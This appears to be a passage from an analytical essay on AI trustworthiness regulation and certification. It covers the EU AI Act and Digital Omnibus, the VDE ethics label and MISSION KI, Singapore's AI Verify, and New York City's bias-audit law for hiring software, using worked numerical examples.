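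No combination of answers makes a system fail the assessment. Organisations can use the parts of the list they find relevant and add others, and the group doesn't guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the seven requirements. Organisations also assess their own systems, a weakness shared by NIST's framework. The group recommended a mixed team, including, for example, data scientists, lawyers, procurement officers, front-line staff and managers. It encourages involving everyone with a stake in the system, but its examples don't include the people the system makes decisions about.

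### The dispute over red lines

Thomas Metzinger, the group member who called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", also thought the Guidelines were too weak. In an op-ed in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, he wrote that he and a colleague had spent months drafting "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. By Metzinger's account, the group's chair asked him to take out the phrase "non-negotiable", and industry representatives and some other members then insisted on removing the term "red lines".

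Häggström (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on text that the group didn't adopt, shared his disappointment and quoted his charge that "industry organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time". Times Higher Education reported that Metzinger told university leaders in a speech that companies had created an industry of "ethics washing" to delay regulation. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI also disappointed Metzinger. In *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the group, asked whether the group's ethicists had been just a fig leaf.

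All of this comes from the side that lost the argument. It is good evidence that the group softened the wording, but weaker evidence of why. A member could reasonably have opposed red lines because nobody can enforce a ban in a voluntary document.

The AI Act later included part of what Metzinger wanted. It bans social scoring, but it excludes military systems, so it doesn't cover autonomous weapons. It also has no general ban on AI that people can't understand or control.

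### Risk tiers and bans

The AI Act became law in 2024. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act prohibits nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, are legal if the system meets a set of requirements. The rules for limited-risk systems mostly require disclosure, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. Everything else is minimal risk and carries no new obligations. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots.

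The tiers sort uses by how much harm they could do, not by how good a particular product is, so credit-scoring software is high-risk whether it works well or badly.

Even the bans require judgements of degree. The ninth prohibition, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A system built for that purpose is illegal outright. An ordinary image generator is illegal if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Adequate safeguards match the state of the art and prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

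Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of attempts. If people make a million attempts, 1,000 get through, and a regulator has to decide whether that is few enough. If other companies then reach 99.99%, the filter could become inadequate without changing.

### One mortgage system, step by step

Suppose a software company sells the mortgage software to the bank. The Act calls the company the provider and the bank the deployer. Under Article 2, the Act applies to anyone who puts a system on the EU market, wherever they are based. The text cited here is the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Once the high-risk rules apply, the software would go through these steps.

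| Step | What comes in degrees | What ends in a yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Nothing, since the quality of the software is irrelevant here | Assessing people's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list |
| Risk management | How likely and how serious each risk is, and how far the vendor can reduce it | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data | How well past loans represent future applicants | Whether they are "sufficiently representative" |
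| Performance | Accuracy, robustness and security | Whether each level is "appropriate" |
| Human oversight | How well loan officers can understand and correct the software | Whether their oversight is effective |
| Conformity assessment | Nothing new | Whether the software meets every requirement |
| CE mark and registration | Nothing | Whether the vendor may sell it |
| Monitoring after sale | How performance changes over time | Whether the vendor must fix, withdraw or report it |

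The Act doesn't set a number for any of the graded judgements. Under Article 9, the vendor tests the software against predefined metrics and thresholds that suit its purpose. It might require the software to predict repayment correctly for at least 90% of test loans, and then measure 92%. The vendor chooses the 90% threshold, although a regulator can later challenge it. The vendor must also state the accuracy in the instructions for use, so the bank at least learns that the software scored 92% as well as that it passed.

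The vendor of credit scoring software carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, and registers the software in an EU database. Independent inspectors, known as notified bodies, assess only some kinds of high-risk system, including certain biometric ones.

The vendor has to meet all the requirements, so 99% accuracy wouldn't make up for failing to keep records. The vendor then adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods and lets a product move freely within the EU market. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the certification as a kind of heuristic, a shortcut that spares people from examining each system themselves. But the mark has no grades, so it doesn't show by how much a product passed.

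The mark also covers only the vendor's duties. The bank has others, such as assigning oversight to competent people and telling applicants that it uses the software. Before first using it, the bank must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. A refused applicant can ask the bank to explain the software's role in the decision. Two banks could buy the same marked product and carry out these duties very differently, like the two hospitals in Ferrario's example.

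After the sale, the vendor has to keep collecting evidence on how the software performs. If interest rates rise and accuracy drops from 92% to 84%, the vendor has to consider whether the software still conforms, and correct or withdraw it if not. A substantial change to the software requires a new conformity assessment. Under Article 82, a regulator can demand action on a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

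### Whether acceptable risk amounts to trustworthiness

Laux and colleagues analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. They note that the Commission saw lack of trust as a main obstacle to the spread of AI and wanted a law to remove it. The proposal banned systems with unacceptable risks and required the risk remaining in high-risk systems to be acceptable. A conformity assessment before sale was supposed to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". Laux and colleagues conclude that the Commission had equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk.

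One objection to the proposal is that it left most judgements about whether a risk is acceptable to developers, who want to sell their products. These are value judgements, and a loan applicant might reasonably think a 5% chance of a wrongful refusal is too high while the vendor considers it excellent. The proposal defined roles for providers, users, distributors and inspectors, but none for the people whose lives a system affects.

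Their other main objection is that people and institutions establish trustworthiness through repeated checks, communication and accountability, and have to keep maintaining it. Nobody can establish it once and for all before a product goes on sale, so Laux and colleagues call the Act's bright line between trustworthy and untrustworthy AI "unfounded".

Notified bodies don't fully reassure Laux and colleagues either. Developers pay these inspectors and seem free to choose among them, so an inspector that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Laux and colleagues also worry that companies could manipulate trust, since the promise that a human is involved tends to reassure people even if that human has little or no effect on the decision.

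The paper includes a supporting literature review, which covers only citizens' trust in public institutions that use AI. A search of two large databases in April 2022 found 541 different papers, of which the review kept 71. Of these, 38 were mainly about what ought to happen and 33 were mainly empirical. The review discusses only the papers that treated citizens' trust in institutions as the outcome, 13 of the first kind and 9 of the second.

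The empirical results are mixed. In one experiment, US residents trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones. In another, people gave more weight to advice from algorithms than from human experts. Japanese respondents trusted government chatbots less on parental support than on sorting waste. People tended to trust AI more when a human stayed involved. None of the empirical studies had participants from the EU, and Laux and colleagues acknowledge that the findings don't generalise to other times and places.

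This evidence supports the doubts about whether a law can make Europeans trust AI. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the legal line is unfounded, because the studies measured people's trust and not whether the systems deserved it. The review also excluded the private sector, so it provides no direct evidence about a bank. The objection to the legal line is a philosophical argument and is best judged as one.

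The argument is partly right, because a test on the day of sale can't establish how software will behave three years later. But Laux and colleagues give too little credit to the 2021 proposal, which already required monitoring after sale and let regulators act against systems that complied but were still dangerous.

The final Act also partly answers the complaint about affected people by giving them the right to an explanation of some decisions and the right to complain to a regulator. Developers still make most of the initial judgements about acceptable risk. Another critique, *Beyond Trustworthy AI*, finds that the final Act has no explicit policy goal about human trust. That may be for the best, since lawmakers can't require the public to trust a company, even if they can require the company to be trustworthy.

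### The case for a legal line

Laux and colleagues don't set out another way to decide whether a product may go on sale, but somebody has to decide. The bank has to decide whether to sign the contract, and a court may have to decide whether the vendor broke the law. These are yes-or-no decisions, so a trustworthiness score of 0.7 helps only if the bank or court also knows whether 0.7 is enough.

Companies also need to know in advance whether their systems comply. Breaching the high-risk rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and it would be unfair to fine a company that could not have known what the law required. A single legal line lets a vendor sell the same product in all 27 member states without negotiating a different level of trustworthiness in each. Regulators can still consider degree after they find a breach, since the size of the fine depends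 partly on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

The same need for certainty came up when governments discussed delaying the high-risk rules. The Commission had proposed starting them once technical standards were ready, or by a set date at the latest. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected from member states, Ireland preferred "fixed predictable timeline extensions" and called them essential for legal certainty. The final law has fixed dates. A flexible date would have matched readiness more closely, but companies couldn't have planned around it.

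The case for bans rests more on ethics than on convenience. Imagine that a government scores every citizen for good behaviour and uses the score to decide who gets public housing. If the scheme is accurate and secure, and halves housing fraud, an assessor who averaged its ratings might well pass it. People who think the state shouldn't treat its citizens this way at all want the scheme ruled out however much fraud it prevents, and a ban does that. The ban would also block a scheme that did more good than harm, and its supporters have to accept that.

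The last part of the case is that graded duties are easy to evade. Suppose the law told banks to keep the gap in approval rates between men and women with similar finances "as small as reasonably possible". A bank with a gap of 12 percentage points could hire consultants to argue that reducing it further would be unreasonable, and a refused applicant would need her own experts to respond. If the law set a limit of 5 points, she would only need to show that the gap exceeded it. Laux and colleagues themselves warn of a related problem, "framework shopping", in which developers not bound by a law can pick whichever set of trustworthiness principles best suits their commercial interests.

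Those three arguments make a strong case for having a line. They also suggest an answer to the charge that the Act confuses acceptable risk with trustworthiness. Acceptable risk could be the minimum for sale, while systems above that minimum differ greatly in how much they deserve to be relied on, just as people who pass a driving test differ in how well they drive. However, the EU sometimes promises far more than a minimum standard can deliver, as when the European Commission writes that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer".

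The argument about evasion also supports the Act as written less than it seems to. It is an argument for fixed limits, such as 5 points, but the high-risk requirements use words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently". A lawyer could argue about "appropriate accuracy" for as long as about "reasonably possible". The vendor's result is a firm yes or no, but it depends on graded duties that the vendor has mostly interpreted for itself.

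Companies can also try to keep a system out of the high-risk category. An AI system can be high-risk if it serves as a safety component of certain products, but the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. The European Union explains that the definition does not include systems intended only for purposes such as user assistance, efficiency or convenience. Classification therefore depends heavily on what the provider intends the system to do. The change may sensibly correct a definition that was too broad, but it gives companies an obvious reason to describe a borderline feature as a convenience.

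### What applies in late 2026

Technical standards are supposed to make the Act's vague words more precise. If a vendor follows a "harmonised" European standard, one listed in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A regulator who disagrees has to show why. A good standard on accuracy could specify how the mortgage vendor should choose test loans and what it should report, even if it didn't set a single required percentage for everyone.

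The standards are very late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026. It covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, so it mainly concerns the organisational dimension. The others were still in development that month, including a planned "AI trustworthiness framework" on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

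According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the delay is one of the main reasons for the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The EU had found that companies faced a heavier burden than expected because neither the standards nor the national bodies responsible for conformity assessment were ready. The Omnibus left the earlier bans in place and moved the dates for high-risk systems.

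| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| The first eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
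| High-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, the AI Act's prohibitions are in force, but its procedure for high-risk systems is not. A bank in the EU can therefore buy mortgage software that has no CE mark under the Act. Other laws still apply to the software, including those on data protection and discrimination.

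Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only gained time. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, and postponing them does not reduce them. Someone who finds the demands too vague could object in much the same way, since the words "appropriate" and "sufficiently" remain. The extra time will still be useful if the missing standards arrive before December 2027 and are specific enough that a vendor could fail to meet them, but after two missed deadlines neither can be relied on.

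The delay also enlarges a gap in the law. Under Article 111, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Mortgage software that a vendor starts selling to banks in November 2027 could therefore avoid requirements that would apply to a rival's identical product first sold in January 2028.

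## A German label that grades each value separately

*From Principles to Practice* (2020), by the AI Ethics Impact Group, proposes an "AI Ethics Label" that would show more than the CE mark's plain pass. The label gives a separate letter grade for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. Its model is the EU energy label, which grades appliances such as fridges from A to G. The group brought together researchers from German institutions and was led by VDE, a German engineering association that writes standards and tests products, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation.

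VDE published a more detailed version, VDE SPEC 90012, in April 2022. In *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, Peylo, Slama and colleagues (2022) cut the six values to five. They replaced justice with fairness, which includes environmental sustainability.

### From a value to something an assessor can check

VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. An assessor can't observe a value such as privacy directly in software, so the method breaks it down in three steps. Criteria define what fulfilling the value requires, and one criterion for privacy is the protection of personal data. Indicators are questions that bear on a criterion, such as how anonymous the data are. Observables are the possible answers, each with a letter, and the assessor picks the one that fits the evidence. If the vendor has only replaced names with codes, the answer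 is "pseudonymization", which is a D.

None of these steps follows logically from the one before. The AI Ethics Impact Group illustrates this with an example from one of its members, the philosopher Christoph Hubig. People who drink from a lake want its water to be good for drinking, while people who fish there want it to feed the fish. A low phosphate level suits the drinkers better than the fish. Both groups can agree on the phosphate reading and still disagree about whether the water is good, because they chose different criteria.

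So whoever writes the criteria is making value judgements, and the group wanted all stakeholders to negotiate them. VDE's procedure for specifications doesn't require that. Peylo and colleagues list 17 experts as the project group. Ten worked for BASF, Siemens, SAP or the inspection company TÜV Süd, and none came from a consumer organisation.

### Working out a privacy grade

Privacy has the shortest list in the specification, with three criteria and eight indicators. The invented answers below show how the bank's mortgage software might score. Each letter grade has a score, from 0 for A to 6 for G.

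| Criterion | Question | Answer | Level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Does the organisation comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law? | Yes | A | 0 |
| Protection of personal data | How anonymous are the data? | Codes replace names | D | 3 |
| Protection of personal data | Can anyone extract personal data from the system? | Only with high effort | C | 2 |
| Protection of personal data | What protects the system against attacks? | Countermeasures and access control, but no penetration tests | C | 2 |
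| Consent and information | Does the consent process include a privacy impact assessment? | Yes, in general terms | C | 2 |
| Consent and information | Can affected people see that assessment? | Yes, in general terms | C | 2 |
| Consent and information | Can affected people correct their data? | Yes, on request | B | 1 |
| Consent and information | Did anyone check the consent process for manipulative design? | Yes, and told users about the effects | D | 3 |

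The assessor first averages the scores within each criterion and rounds the result. Data processing gets 0, an A. Protection of personal data gets (3 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 2.33, which rounds to 2, a C. Consent and information gets (2 + 2 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 2, also a C. The assessor then averages the three criteria in the same way to get (0 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1.33, which rounds to 1, so the software gets a B for privacy.

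The instruction is to round "to the next integer", which presumably means the nearest one. If it means rounding up, the second criterion becomes a D and the software gets a C for privacy. The worked example in the specification rounds 0.5 to 1, which fits both readings.

A few special rules modify the averages. Some indicators are "positive anchors", where an A gives the whole criterion an A. Data anonymity is one of these, which makes sense because data with no personal information can't leak any. With a "negative anchor", a G gives the whole criterion a G. Assessors can skip some questions that don't apply. If a system uses several datasets or models, the worst one determines the answer to each question.

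The B in this example depends on the first row. Without it, the software would average 2 and get a C, so the vendor gains a letter by obeying a law that it has to obey anyway. Anchors apply only within a criterion, so a "no" on the GDPR gives a G for data processing but doesn't cap the overall privacy grade. A product that violates the GDPR but gets an A on the other two criteria would average (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2 and could advertise a C for privacy.

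The AI Ethics Impact Group had recommended minimum requirements instead of averages because it considered every indicator necessary. For example, checking a system for bias is no use if the company does nothing about the bias it finds. Water quality ratings also use minimum requirements, so a bad phosphate level lowers the rating whatever the salt level is. Under the strictest version, the weakest-link rule, the mortgage software would get a D for privacy instead of a B.

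The group admitted that its method gives a company little reason to improve any single answer beyond the minimum for its grade, and suggested adding a plus sign to reward those that did. Peylo and colleagues switched to averages without giving a reason. Averages reward every improvement unless rounding hides it, but they also let a good grade on one criterion offset a bad grade on an unrelated one. Fairness has three criteria: fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. Suppose the mortgage vendor does nothing about bias and gets a G on the first. If it monitors its suppliers and runs its servers on renewable energy, it can get an A on the other two, and the average is a C. A loan applicant who saw "Fairness: C" would not know that the good grades were for supply chain conditions and sustainability.

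### Why the values get separate letters

The designers merge a great deal within each value but grade the values separately, partly because different uses have different needs. The AI Ethics Impact Group suggests that a court needs more privacy and fairness than a factory, and that reliability may matter most in medicine. Values can also conflict, and to give a single grade, the designers would have to decide in advance how to weigh them for every buyer.

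The other reason is to separate describing a system from deciding whether it is acceptable. Hallensleben (2023), who led the VDE project, contrasted a description such as "Privacy A, Transparency D" with explicit ethical rules, such as one that puts a child's life above an old person's. People who would never agree on such rules could still agree on what a product does. The designers leave it to regulators and buyers to decide what is good enough.

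To help with that decision, the group adopted a risk matrix by Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig. One axis is how much harm the system could do, including how many people it affects and whether it threatens their rights. The group warns against multiplying the size of a harm by its probability, because that could give a nuclear accident the same score as going out without an umbrella before a storm. The other axis is how dependent people are on the system's decisions. They are less dependent if a human reviews those decisions, or if they can challenge them or go elsewhere. The same recommendation algorithm could rank low on both axes when it advertises clothes and high on both when it controls access to medicines.

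The matrix has five classes. Class 0 needs no rating, and the group expected most AI systems to fall there. In class 4, which includes autonomous weapons, nobody should use AI. The requirements rise through the classes in between. In the group's example, a class 2 system might need at least a B for every value.

Suppose the bank puts mortgage decisions in class 2 and adopts that rule. It is also considering using the same software to choose which customers get a mortgage brochure, and it sets lower requirements for that use.

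| Value | Software's grade | Required for mortgage decisions | Required for brochures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | D | B | E |
| Accountability | B | B | D |
| Privacy | B | B | C |
| Fairness | C | B | D |
| Reliability | B | B | D |

The software is good enough for the brochures but not for the mortgages. The test is still pass/fail, but it has five thresholds instead of one, and everyone can see them if the buyer publishes its requirements. The vendor then knows it missed by two letter grades on transparency and one on fairness, and an applicant who thinks a B for privacy is too lenient can object to that specific requirement. Objecting is harder under the AI Act, which requires "appropriate" accuracy and lets the vendor pick the figure.

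The matrix also takes into account the organisation around the software. If the bank introduces a quick appeal, applicants depend less on the software's first answer, and a lower grade might be enough. If every other bank in town buys the same product, applicants can't go elsewhere, and the required grade should rise even though the code hasn't changed.

It's less clear that the grades themselves are independent of how a system is used. The group says that a tool for predicting whether convicts will reoffend gets the same rating whether a parole board or a team planning support after release uses it. But Peylo and colleagues include questions about whether the data fit the "intended purpose", and data that suit one of those purposes may not suit the other. A buyer with a new use would have to redo at least part of the rating.

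A more recent German standard builds the thresholds into the assessment. According to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), VDE developed the MISSION KI standard with the consultancy PwC, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and two testing organisations, and the partners presented it in November 2025. It is for systems below the AI Act's high-risk level, so the mortgage software wouldn't qualify. According to *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools, the standard draws partly on VDE SPEC 90012 but uses grades from A to D. A company first rates its system's need for protection on each criterion as high, moderate or low, and a high need requires an A. The system passes only if it reaches every required grade, and the result lapses if the system's purpose changes or the developer modifies it significantly.

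### AI Verify measures without grading

Singapore launched its own testing scheme, AI Verify, in May 2022, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*. A company fills in a checklist about its processes, and a software toolkit runs technical tests on the model. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* covers 11 principles, some of which need only one of these two kinds of evidence and some both.

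AI Verify checks claims that companies make about their own systems, but it "does not define ethical standards (i.e. no pass or fail)", according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023). The checklist now has a tool that produces a summary report, but the Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the report as showing a company's "alignment" with the framework and where it could improve.

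In 2023, the toolkit's technical tests covered fairness, explainability and robustness. They worked only on traditional models, such as those that approve or refuse loan applications, and not on generative AI. By the following year, the AI Verify Foundation (2024) also offered safety benchmarks for applications built on language models, and automated red-teaming.

These tests can reveal unequal outcomes that the German grades miss. The VDE questions on fairness during development cover whether the vendor defined fairness, chose metrics, analysed its data for bias and consulted the people affected, but not what the metrics showed. A vendor could get an A on that criterion for software that approves 30% more men than women with similar finances, as long as the vendor had documented everything and involved the right groups. A technical test would report the gap, but the buyer would still have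 to decide whether a gap of, say, 7 percentage points is too large, and AI Verify gives no guidance on that.

According to the AI Verify Foundation's guide to its toolkit, companies can also design their own AI Verify reports, and the charts they choose determine which tests they need to run. A vendor with poor fairness results could leave fairness out. The foundation provides templates that follow the full framework, and only unmodified reports that comply with the framework count as official, so a buyer should ask for an official one.

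### How far to believe the letters

Most VDE letters depend on somebody's judgement, whereas the energy label depends on a physical measurement of the electricity a fridge uses. Two assessors could easily judge the same product differently, and Peylo and colleagues report no trial in which separate assessors did so, so we can't tell from the specification how often they would agree. Some questions leave little room for dispute, such as whether renewable sources supply at least 80% of a data centre's energy. There is much more room when assessors grade how much effort it takes to understand a system, where an A means "no effort" and a B means "little effort".

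A single disagreement can change the final grade. In the privacy example, the assessor decided that extracting personal data from the software would take "high effort", which earns a C. Suppose a second assessor thinks it would be easy, and the vendor has published a report that warns users of the risk. That answer earns an F, because this question has no D or E. The average for protection of personal data is then (3 + 5 + 2) / 3 = 3.33. This lowers its grade to a D and the grade for privacy as a whole from a B to a C.

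The seven-letter scale therefore looks more precise than it is. Several questions use only some of the letters, and the one about the GDPR uses just A and G. Averaging the grades also assumes that the step from A to B is worth the same as the step from F to G, which nobody has shown. The label shows no margin of error, so a B looks the same whether two teams spent a month checking it or one person filled it in quickly.

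The AI Ethics Impact Group chose five to seven levels as a compromise between showing real differences and keeping the label readable at a glance. Andreas Kaminski, one of its members, told the University of Stuttgart that people can understand how the scheme arrives at a valuation. That is true if the vendor publishes the answers behind each letter. A sceptical buyer needs those answers to test whether the grade changes when the GDPR question is dropped, or when the lowest answer is used instead of the average.

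Self-rating makes the problem worse, since vendors have an interest in deciding that extraction takes "high effort". The group suggested in a footnote that grades A to D should need an independent assessment, while manufacturers could declare grades E to G themselves. This is a clever idea, because few companies would lie to get a low grade. But the 2022 rules for determining grades don't include it. They even let a company that builds a product from other firms' components reuse the suppliers' grades without rechecking them. MISSION KI requires companies to document their evidence, but outside validation is optional there too.

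None of this shows that vendors inflate their grades. Finding out would require comparing self-ratings with independent ratings of the same products, and there may be too few rated products to do that. There appears to be no public count of products with a VDE rating, and VDE's AI page, which still offers version 1.0 of the specification, lists none. The OECD lists no use cases for MISSION KI, but it relies on users to submit them and the standard is only a year old. Some companies may use the grades privately to set targets for their developers, which neither source would show.

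Low uptake wouldn't be surprising for a voluntary label. The energy label is useful partly because the law makes manufacturers display it on inefficient fridges as well as efficient ones, whereas a vendor whose software gets an F for privacy has no reason to display a voluntary label. The AI Ethics Impact Group asked the European Commission to prepare legislation that would give the AI label a similar status to the energy label. It also warned that a simple quality mark would be inadequate, but the EU chose the CE mark.

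## New York City's bias audit law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use hiring software to publish bias audit scores, but it sets no minimum score. This is roughly the reverse of the CE mark, which tells buyers that a product meets the requirements but gives no score. The law was enacted in late 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023 after two delays. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, New York was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

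### What employers have to do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or rank people applying for a job or a promotion. A program that only transcribes interviews doesn't count. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

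Whether the law applies therefore depends on how an organisation uses the software, as well as on the software itself. Suppose two firms buy the same program for scoring résumés. The first needs an audit because it gives the score 60% of the weight in deciding whom to hire. The second doesn't, because it gives the score 30% and the interview 40%.

An employer can't use a covered tool if its last bias audit is more than a year old. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer still hires the auditor, so Laux and colleagues' worry about EU inspectors who want repeat business applies here too. The audit normally uses data on real applicants, which employers with the same tool can pool.

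The employer then posts a summary on the jobs section of its website, with the number of applicants and the results for each group. It also has to notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative selection process if there is one, but the employer doesn't have to offer one, so an applicant who objects to the software may have to apply elsewhere. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this provision when it describes a right to "opt out" by asking for another process.

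Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 34 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85.

Readers usually compare this ratio with 0.80 because of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines from 1978. Under that rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 suggests that a hiring practice may disadvantage a group and warrants investigation. The women's ratio in the example is above 0.80, but it would have been below if the tool had selected 31 women instead of 34.

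Local Law 144 doesn't include the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. One of the city's worked examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", and its impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer with that result could keep using the tool if it published the figures and sent the required notices, but the employer might still lose a discrimination case under other laws.

A ratio is also an odd measure to set a threshold on, because it can be higher even when the gap between selection rates is larger. A tool that selects 90% of men and 73% of women has a ratio of 0.81 and a gap of 17 percentage points, while a tool that selects 4% of men and 3% of women has a ratio of 0.75 and a gap of one point.

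For tools that give applicants a score instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, the selection rate is 2% for women and 18% for men, a ratio of 0.11. The minimum calculation that the city requires would not show this difference.

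### What the ratio leaves out

A tool that picks applicants at random would have an impact ratio of about 1.0 in a large enough sample, because it would select every group at about the same rate. But it would be useless for finding applicants who can do the job. A well-designed skills test might have a ratio of 0.85, so anyone comparing the two tools only by their published ratios would choose the random one.

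The federal guidelines address this in a second step, which the National Law Review describes as a way for an employer to show that a selection method with unequal results is still related to the job and necessary for the business. New York adopted the ratio without this second step. The audit also doesn't compare how often the tool wrongly rejects good candidates from each group. Amsterdam's bias tests on a welfare fraud model, discussed in a later section, did include wrongful flags.

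The law does cover some combined groups. Auditors have to calculate ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for all 14 combinations of the two, so an audit can show that a tool treats Black women badly even if its averages for women and for Black applicants are good. But the law doesn't require ratios for age or disability. Suppose the 100 women in the first example include 30 who are over 50, and the tool selects 3 of them, along with 31 of the 70 younger women. The selection rate is 10% for the older women and 44% for the younger ones, but the audit reports only the ratio of 0.85 for women as a whole.

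Age is a realistic example. According to *Null Compliance*, the first case of algorithmic hiring bias that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) settled, in 2023, involved software that automatically screened out older applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list demographic inclusiveness among the law's problems. Their firm sells software for these audits, so they know the calculations well but also have a product to promote.

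A single selection can also change a small group's ratio a lot. In another of the city's worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men, which gives the women a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more of the women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The city therefore lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate. This is a sensible compromise, but *Null Compliance* found that employers had left out 20% of their ratios on these grounds, mostly for indigenous groups.

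*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also points out that the rules leave open how auditors get access to an algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. An audit can exclude periods from the historical data if it discloses that choice. An employer could therefore leave out a quarter with very poor results, and an applicant would have to read the explanation of the data to notice.

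### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

*Null Compliance* investigated how many employers were following the law a few months after it took effect. The researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students searched between 24 October and 9 November 2023. The researchers checked the students' findings, then emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

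| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not listing jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only by email.

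The table doesn't establish how many employers broke the law, because there are several possible reasons why the students found no audit for about 95% of them. An employer might not have used such software, might have decided that the law didn't apply to its use, or might never have heard of the law. It might also have been waiting for an auditor, have kept a completed audit private, or have posted one where the students didn't look. Some of these are violations and others aren't, and an outsider can't tell them apart. The researchers called this situation "null compliance".

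The share of covered employers that posted an audit can't be calculated without knowing how many employers the law covered. If 100 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city were using covered tools, 14 audits would be a rate of 14%. If only 20 were, the rate would be 70%. Both calculations assume that every employer that posted an audit had to, but one posted its audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

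Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said it didn't apply to them. Some were surely right, but an employer can put itself outside the law by describing the software's score as one factor among several, and applicants can't check how much weight the score really had.

The audits that employers published looked very good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios across 13 reports below 0.80. This could mean that the tools treat groups fairly evenly, or that employers withheld worse results. *Null Compliance* cites interviews with people in the auditing industry, who said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.80. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

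An employer with a bad result has a reason to withhold it. A fine of $1,500 a day for one continuing violation adds up to at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.60 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The researchers' data was consistent with employers withholding bad results, but they couldn't prove it. They did know of one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.80 for two groups. The 377 good ratios are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general.

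### The Comptroller's audit of the city

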